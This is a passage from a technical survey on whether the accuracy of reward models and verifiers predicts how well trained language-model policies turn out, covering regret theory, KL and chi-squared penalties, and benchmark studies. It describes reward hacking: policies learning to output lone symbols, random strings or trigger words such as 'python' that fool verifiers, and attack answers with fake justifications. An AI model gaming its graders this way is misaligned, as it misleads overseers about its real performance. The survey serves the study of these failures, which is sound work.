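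*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a calculation with five possible outputs to show that the course of training also depends on which outputs a judge gets wrong. One judge overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of the reference policy's responses. As the KL penalty weakens, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The other judge overrates a worthless output that the reference policy already produces half the time, and true quality declines from the start. An accuracy test would easily detect the second judge's error, since it affects half of all responses. The first judge would probably pass, and the early rise in true quality would also make it look good.

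### Low error with high regret

Theorists state the problem in terms of *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than a good comparison policy. Several have proved that a judge with low average error can still lead to high regret.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They measure a learned reward's average error on a fixed data distribution and ask how bad the policy that maximizes that reward can be. They show that if the data give every action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. For single responses, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of at most $\varepsilon/p$ on a response with probability $p$, so if $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with the smallest $p$, no bad response can outscore the best one.

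The other result fixes the average error first and then chooses the data distribution. However small the error, there are data distributions on which a judge can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. The construction starts from a bad policy whose behaviour almost never appears in the data. The learned reward gives that behaviour the maximum score and equals the true reward everywhere else, so the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward. The average error stays low because the behaviour is so rare in the data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures still occur when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

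A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so the encouraging result formally applies. But the result requires an error smaller than the probability of the rarest bad response, which is tiny. One string found in a search for high-scoring text, described below, had a reference probability of about $10^{-582}$.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a version for methods that sample responses from a reference policy and ask an imperfect judge to score them. Rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the judge's mean squared error under the reference policy. For best-of-n they construct problems in which the regret is at least about

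$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the comparison policy stays close to the reference. The judge's mistakes in these problems fall on rare responses that a large batch is likely to contain. For example, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could mean that the judge is exact on almost everything and overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point, a mistake that best-of-10,000 would probably find. In their experiments, choosing among 8,192 samples with a small reward model made one language model worse at school mathematics than it had been without any selection.

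Squared error depends on the scale of the judge's scores, which best-of-n ignores. Reward models are usually tested on pairs, but Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a low *pairwise* error can't bound regret in expected reward across all problems. Pairwise error is an average over random pairs of responses. A pair counts as 1 if the judge reverses the true order, and as 1/2 if exactly one of the judge and the truth has a tie. When the true reward has no upper limit, then for any $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$, any method that works from samples and scores, and any number $\gamma$, there is a problem in which the judge's pairwise error is at most $\varepsilon$ but the method's regret is at least $\gamma$.

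The proof uses a judge that gives the same top score to every response in a region $S$, which has probability $1/M$ under the reference policy, and 0 to everything else. The method therefore cannot use the scores to tell good responses in $S$ from bad ones. The proof then picks a part $P$ of $S$, with probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy, that the method returns at least as often as the average part of that size. Responses in $P$ or outside $S$ have true value 0, and the rest of $S$ has true value $V$. A comparison policy that samples only from the valuable part has expected value $V$. At least a share $\varepsilon M$ of the method's choices from $S$ fall in $P$, so its regret is at least $\varepsilon M V$. The judge errs only on pairs with exactly one response in $P$, which gives a pairwise error of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Raising $V$ therefore makes the regret arbitrarily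 large without changing the judge's accuracy.

The result is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because a method in this example may still choose well nearly every time. With $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guaranteed regret is 1% of $V$, so it is huge only when $V$ is. The theorem shows only that pairwise accuracy alone can't limit the loss in reward, since it ignores how much better one response is than another.

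Unlimited scores cause a different problem for the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that the judge's score is true quality plus a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, with no improvement in true quality.

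The proof uses a policy that shifts a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the original policy's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new policy that sends one response in 100,000 to scores above a million raises the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.00015 nats. Its other responses stay the same, so training appears to succeed while almost nothing improves. Kwa and colleagues point out that this is only one family of high-scoring policies and that training may not find it.

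They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although the results for random text were ambiguous. A direct search for text that the larger model scores highly found the improbable string mentioned above. A policy that used it 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. That is reassuring about this particular failure in this model, but a judge can have an exploit without heavy tails, as Judge A does even though its scores never exceed 1.5.

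### When the guarantees return

The penalty on KL divergence does provide some protection when the judge's errors are bounded. Wahi applies a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to the average amount by which the judge overrates a policy's responses. If the errors lie in an interval of width $w$, this average can change by at most

$$w\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/2}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so a more accurate judge gets no better guarantee. Beyond 2 nats, the limit is larger than $w$ and therefore uninformative, because the change can never exceed $w$.

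You also can't tell from distance alone which policies are most exposed to the judge's errors. In another of Wahi's examples, the judge overrates one of three equally likely outputs. A policy that moves 0.28 nats away from that output is safer than one that moves 0.013 nats towards it.

A guarantee that uses both the judge's error and the policy's movement requires a measure that is more sensitive to large density ratios. Huang and colleagues use the *coverage coefficient*, the average density ratio over the trained policy's own responses:

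$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|r - r_{\mathrm{true}}|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Judge A has a root-mean-square error of 0.015. At $\beta = 0.1$, the coverage coefficient of its policy is about 25, which limits the average error to 0.075 points. At $\beta = 0.05$, the coefficient is about 7,700 and the limit is 1.32 points. The policy's actual average error is almost exactly that high, because nearly all of the judge's error is on the responses that became much more likely.

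*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a similar guarantee based on the correlation between the judge's score and the true reward. Its lower bound on the true improvement rises with the judge's score and falls as the policy moves away from the reference, but falls less when the correlation is higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees an improvement for Judge A, whose correlation with correctness is 0.9995. Even with that correlation, it guarantees none at $\beta = 0.05$, where the policy is worse than the reference.

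Assumptions about the judge's errors can also restore a guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They concede independence probably fails in practice. It certainly fails for an exploit, where the judge makes its largest errors on worthless responses.

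Low pairwise error becomes useful again when the goal is win rate instead of expected reward. The win rate is the chance that a policy's response is truly better than one from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. Sriraman and Block use the same density-ratio bound to show that, for best-of-n, the judge's estimate of the win rate is off by at most $n$ times its pairwise error. Judge A's pairwise error is 0.013%, so its estimate for best-of-1,000 is off by at most 13 percentage points. They also prove that best-of-n, with a well-chosen $n$, achieves nearly the best guarantee possible for win rate, and they suggest that this helps explain its success in practice. But a slightly worse response and a disastrous one count as the same loss under win rate, so the guarantee suits comparisons of chat answers better than tasks in which a rare response could do serious harm.

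Too large an $n$ still leads to reward hacking, so one proposed variant returns a random response from the top $1/M$ of the $n$ samples. However large $n$ is, this makes no response much more than $M$ times likelier than it was before selection. With $M = 4$ and a large $n$, Judge A would select right answers 99.96% of the time, because exploits would make up only a tiny part of the top quarter.

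For training, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1. The best policy then has the form

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher score now raises a response's probability in proportion instead of exponentially. At $\beta = 0.05$, no response under Judge A can become more than 30 times likelier, and the policy is 99.87% right, compared with 12% under the KL penalty. The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same pressure under the two penalties, so this comparison flatters the new one. But exploits would reach half of the output only if $\beta$ fell to about 0.0001.

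The general guarantee is that, with the chi-squared penalty, a developer needs only enough preference data to cover the good policy they hope to match, and the trained policy is never much worse than the reference. Without a suitable penalty, the data may have to cover every policy that training could consider, including bad ones.

Any limit on the density ratio also limits how much more likely good responses can become. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that can make each response at most 30 times as likely will solve it no more than 0.3% of the time. Developers who want to teach a skill that the reference policy rarely shows have to allow much larger ratios. The judge's average error under the reference policy then guarantees very little about its error under the trained policy, and its errors on the responses the trained policy can reach matter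 most.

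## Does a judge's accuracy predict how well the trained policy turns out?

Even without a guarantee, clean accuracy could be a useful guide if judges that do well on ordinary tests usually produce good policies. To find out, researchers train the same policy against many judges and compare the results with the judges' test scores.

### Studies that compare many judges

Some early results suggested that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained the policies on QA-Feedback, a set of questions that need long answers, using reward models built on Longformer, a language model for long texts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, policy quality correlated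 negatively with scores on RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models.

Other studies found a positive relationship. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved,

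$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the judge, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized against the gold judge with the same settings. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Wen and colleagues call this correlation weak. That seems harsh, but accuracy leaves 43% of the variation unexplained for best-of-n and 59% for PPO, and judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality. The design also favored a strong correlation, because the judges differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, whereas judges on a public leaderboard differ in many other ways.

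*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a more varied set. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model chose the best of 16 responses.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models from a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Judges with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. These policies scored close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model. Performance dropped sharply when the judge and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts, even if the judge scored near the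 top of the benchmark.

Accuracy therefore helps to rule out bad judges, and it predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. The difference is partly because the policy can improve only so much, and once every decent judge gets it to that limit, there is little variation left to predict.

### Testing on the wrong responses

Accuracy on a benchmark can also mislead because the benchmark's responses differ from those in training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematics, where correctness supplies the true reward. They kept the same 14 reward models and varied only the benchmark, in 16 ways.

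They compared each benchmark with a measure they call the degree of overoptimization. As best-of-n goes up to 1,024 samples, let $f$ be the reward curve for the gold judge and $g$ the curve for the judge under test, both as functions of $x = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The measure is the area between the curves relative to the area under the gold curve:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

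The share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a benchmark explained ($r^2$) depended heavily on where its answers came from:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$, Mistral policy | $r^2$, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, a human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, a human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
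| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row describes how RewardBench tests mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, and GPT-4o's step-by-step solutions average 407. A judge can therefore tell many correct answers from wrong ones by length and style, without checking the mathematics. This doesn't work when one policy writes all the answers in much the same style.

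Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match $\gamma$. One design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of only 0.74 for PPO results, while another design exceeded 0.83. $\gamma$ also doesn't distinguish exploits from noise, because a judge that is merely noisy falls short of the gold curve too.

The choice of benchmark matters outside mathematics too. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality after reinforcement learning, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%.

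Wen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the judge on the policy's own responses. The rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the trained policy's quality rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy at comparing excellent responses with middling ones best predicted the outcome of PPO, while accuracy at comparing middling responses with poor ones best predicted the outcome of best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so the judge needs to be right about better responses than the policy writes at the start.

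### Score spread and learning speed

Accuracy depends only on the order of a judge's scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a judge can rank every response correctly and still teach very slowly. Without a KL penalty, the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters is

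$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write score close to $\bar r$, every term is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

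$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the judge's score, regardless of the judge's accuracy.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues put their judges on a common scale before comparing them. The variance can still be low after this step. For example, a judge might score gibberish at −1 and every fluent answer between 0.50 and 0.51. Its scores cover a wide range overall, but a policy that always writes fluently would get nearly the same score every time. The same judge could still work well for training a less fluent policy, which is why Razin and colleagues can also prove that different starting policies need different judges.

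Their most extreme theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate judge and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate judge scores one good response far above all the others, so training quickly finds that response, and the errors among the others hardly matter.

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and a separate reward model as the gold judge. Razin and colleagues trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

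| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the sixth judge raised the gold score much more slowly than training with less accurate judges. In the first two passes over the prompts, one of the learned judges raised it more than the gold judge, whose reward variance was only 0.256. After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

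Those negative correlations are due in large part to the artificial sixth judge. The other five judges rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the two measures predict the ranking of their policies equally well. Ranking the five by accuracy on the dataset almost reverses that order. For judges that developers might actually train, the experiment supports testing accuracy on the policy's responses at least as strongly as it supports measuring variance.

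A wide spread of scores speeds up training without making it safer. In a second experiment, RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model with low accuracy, had the highest score variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest increases in its own score, but not the largest increases in gold score. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained against accurate judges usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence, and that the gold score could flatten or fall when training against a less accurate judge went on long enough. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so their spread makes no difference and a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal. This is another reason accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

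### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) divides a judge's errors into harmful, benign and beneficial. If a judge scores a response below the policy's current average, training generally makes that response less likely, so exactly how far below rarely matters.

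Errors on rare responses can be benign too, which seems to conflict with the danger of a rare exploit. The difference is in how long training lasts. Suppose the judge is wrong by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of responses $\mathcal{Z}$. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the judge's score and on the true reward gives policies within $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

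where $B$ bounds the size of the vectors that represent responses in their simplified model. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the misjudged responses must have a total probability below about one in a million at $T = 1$, and below one in 24 billion at $T = 2$. The guarantee covers short training and soon says nothing about an exploit that a longer run could find.

A judge's error can help when it keeps the policy away from mediocre responses. For example, the best response might have a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%, and the rest a reward of −1. The average reward is then 0. In the simplified model, each response's log-probability score initially grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.4 for the mediocre response and 0.05 for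 the best one, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and then takes a long time to leave it. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best response's score then grows at a rate of 0.095, while the mediocre one's score falls.

The same mechanism can delay reward hacking. If a rare exploit scores a little higher than common right answers, the policy settles on the right answers first, as it did with the mediocre response. Reinforcement learning could then look safe for a long time, even if best-of-n would find the exploit in one large batch.

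*Harm-aware accuracy* uses these ideas to forgive some mistakes. Even if the preferred response $y^+$ doesn't outscore every rejected response $y_k^-$, the new measure counts the test case as right when every rejected response scores below the policy's average $\bar V$:

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\, \bar V\}$$

Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against 13 public reward models, with another reward model as the gold judge. The values below follow from their results for each judge. "Gain lost" is how much less the gold score rose with the top-scoring judge than with the judge that turned out best.

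| Policy | Rank correlation: accuracy | Rank correlation: harm-aware | Gain lost: accuracy | Gain lost: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was a better predictor for the two Llama policies but made little difference for the others. With only 13 judges, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these comes close. Twelve of the 13 judges also raised the Qwen policy's gold score by similar amounts, between 2.0 and 2.3, so small differences decide most of the ranking. These accuracies were measured on the training prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor, with a rank correlation of about −0.4 for the smaller Llama policy.

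### Telling exploits from other causes

A low correlation between accuracy and policy quality is weak evidence that optimization exploits the more accurate judges, because the correlation can be low for reasons unrelated to robustness. A policy learns slowly from a judge whose scores are closely spaced, even if the judge has no exploit. Harmless errors lower a judge's accuracy without making the policy worse, and a ceiling on policy performance hides the differences between good judges. Testing a judge on the wrong responses is a robustness problem only when optimization pushes the policy toward the responses that the test missed. A judge can fail without that pressure if its training data didn't include the kind of prompt the policy is given.

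Comparing the judge's score with true quality during training can help show whether a policy turned out poorly because it learned slowly from the judge or because it exploited the judge's errors. If learning was slow, both measures rise slowly, whereas with reward hacking the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Wen and colleagues modelled a judge with purely random errors, whose score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the judge's pairwise accuracy is $a$, each extra point of its score corresponds to an average of $\cos^2(\pi a)$ extra points of true quality. That is half a point at 75% accuracy and 0.9 points at 90%. In this model, stronger selection always raises true quality on average, but by less when the judge is less accurate. A fall in true quality therefore suggests errors of another kind. In their best-of-n experiments,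 with judges of similar accuracy, the gold score hardly fell under one gold judge but fell noticeably under another. The second gold judge was trained on labels of which 15% were flipped, so its own errors may explain some of the fall.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides a clearer case, comparing reward models of different sizes. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge raised its score largely by writing longer answers. The 72-billion-parameter judge was harder to exploit. Answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. The developers concluded that a judge's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score.

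Some judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so the reasons can be checked too. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of these judges' verdicts barely predicted how well the policies trained with them performed. A score that also counted the quality of their reasons correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. This matters for robustness because a policy can exploit a judge that reaches correct verdicts through a shortcut. The finding suggests choosing judges by a stricter measure of accuracy rather than choosing less accurate judges.

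The worst failure in these studies came from internlm2-1_8b-reward, which ranked sixth in accuracy among the 13 judges Shang and colleagues used, with 82.8% on the training prompts. Training with it lowered the gold score of the smaller Llama policy by 1.95 and that of the Qwen policy by 0.97, while every other judge raised both. Yet it gave the OLMo policy the largest gain of all 13. The Llama and Qwen policies may have found an exploit that OLMo did not, but the gold scores alone can't confirm this. The case fits the claim that average accuracy hides failures, but not the claim that more accurate judges are less safe. None of the five judges with higher accuracy on the same prompts failed this way, and internlm's score of 39.0 on RewardBench 2 was one of the lowest in the group.

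## Have more accurate judges been exploited more in training?

The failed internlm run is a single case, and correlations across many judges aren't enough to distinguish exploitation from slow learning. A more direct test is to train the same policy against judges of different accuracy and track both the judge's score and a more trusted one. If the third claim holds, the gap between the two scores should grow more under the more accurate judges. Researchers have found one striking case of this and several cases of the opposite.

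### A fine-tuned verifier that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with rule-based verifiers for mathematics. Their *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, was about 99% or higher. Their *recall*, the share of right answers that they accepted, was lower, falling to between 78% and 88% on the hardest of four datasets, depending on the set of rules. For example, the rules rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

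To recover such answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier. On these rejected answers, it had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49. They then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own written verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. Precision rose to 0.73 and recall to 0.62.

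Huang and colleagues then used each version to help train the same policy, the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B, on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. They trained it with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, and used no KL penalty. As the gold judge, GPT-4o graded fresh responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. They repeated the experiment with a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and a broader science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. They also tried general-verifier, a published model that other researchers had trained for this task.

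| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The first two score columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last shows scores on a science benchmark. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run.

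With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward on DeepScaleR rose sharply after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's reward fell sharply, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to output single symbols, such as an opening bracket, or long strings of random characters, which the verifier often accepted. The same verifier also failed on the other two datasets, after about 400 and 200 steps, so the failure was probably not bad luck in one run. With the untrained model, and with the rules alone, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's.

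The two versions differed very little in accuracy once they were part of the full reward, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that the more accurate judge is less safe. On a test set from DeepScaleR, the hybrid verifier had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.968 with the untrained model, and 0.983 and 0.973 with the fine-tuned one. Two rewards of almost equal accuracy led to very different results, which strongly supports the first claim, that average accuracy hides exploitable failures. It supports the third less, because the difference in accuracy was too small to explain the difference in outcome.

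The prompts also differed in the accuracy tests. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the original problem, while the untrained verifier's prompt contained only the two answers to compare. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the longer prompt.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked 16 model-based verifiers directly. They wrote 13 kinds of worthless answer, including empty symbols, random text and assurances that the answer was correct, and tried each kind on 471 problems. The table shows the ten verifiers whose accuracy they had measured on the answers that the rules rejected.

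| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Attacks accepted | Hacking in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 6.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.54 | 23.7% | Not tested |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 8.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 22.8% | Not tested |
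| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 3.7% | Not tested |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.1% | Not tested |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | No |

xVerify-3B is among the most accurate verifiers in the table and accepted almost none of the attacks. In training, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The policy finished with 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint under the untrained model and 17.8% under the fine-tuned one. General-verifier had even better recall but accepted far more attacks, including 28.5% of the answers that came with a fake justification. The policy apparently never learned to exploit it.

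More accurate verifiers tended to accept somewhat fewer attacks. The rank correlation between F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the share of accepted attacks is −0.42. Ten verifiers are too few to establish a trend, but the third claim predicts a positive correlation. Verifiers with similar accuracy can also differ widely in robustness. Qwen2.5-1.5B and its math variant have almost the same precision and recall, yet the math variant accepted nearly four times as many attacks.

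Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for xVerify's resistance. Most of the other verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and misleading text in the answer can steer that reasoning. xVerify gives its verdict directly, so it has no written reasoning to steer. Training on plain right-or-wrong verdicts may also teach a verifier to ignore surface details, whereas learning to write explanations can make it pick up more stylistic cues. Both reasons are plausible, but xVerify and general-verifier were also trained on different data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the output format.

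Larger models were often more robust, but not always. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the share of accepted attacks fell from 6.2% with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% with 72 billion, but the 72-billion-parameter mathematical model accepted 12.0%. The fake justifications fooled the 32-billion-parameter general model 16.6% of the time but never fooled the 14- or 72-billion-parameter ones. The most robust verifier, xVerify-0.5B, was also the smallest.

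The attack results poorly predicted what happened in training. The untrained model accepted 20.8% of the random strings and the fine-tuned model 10.6%, but the policy learned to use random strings against the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the untrained model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same policy readily produced symbols and gibberish for the fine-tuned one. A fixed list of attacks measures how often typical attempts succeed, but a policy can repeat whichever attempt succeeds most.

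### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Why do judges with similar accuracy hold up so differently? Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. Random errors are the easiest to analyse. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\rho^+$ the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. The expected reward is then

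$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes the first term. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which shrinks it but leaves its direction unchanged as long as this factor is positive. In one reviewed experiment, which used the related algorithm PPO, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The factor was 0.2, yet the policy's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

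Errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous. In another experiment from the review, a verifier for arithmetic tasks also accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy's true accuracy was 0.6% at the end of training, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because it earned too little reward compared with honest answers.

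An exploit is also more dangerous when it works on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gave each of 64 prompts a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer. It varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false acceptance rate constant. Hacking increased with sharing at every learning rate at which training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the policy, which suggests that the policy learns the exploit on some prompts and carries it over to others. The opening bracket that fooled the fine-tuned verifier could likewise be given as an answer to any problem.

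*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven deliberately degraded verifiers with an exact reward. Two measurements made before training predicted which of four patterns a run would follow: how often the verifier preferred the worse of two responses, and whether it erred toward accepting or rejecting. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that simulated monitors whose errors a policy can't exploit do at least as well as real monitors that are equally or more accurate.

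### Comparisons in which the better judge held up better

The most direct test of the third claim so far goes against it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using eight language models as judges in 12 combinations. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training as its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct solution from the policy above a random incorrect one.

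To measure exploitation, Wang set a passing score for each judge and tracked the share of wrong answers that passed. If this share starts at $F_0$ and later reaches $F$, the depth of the hacking is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0},$$

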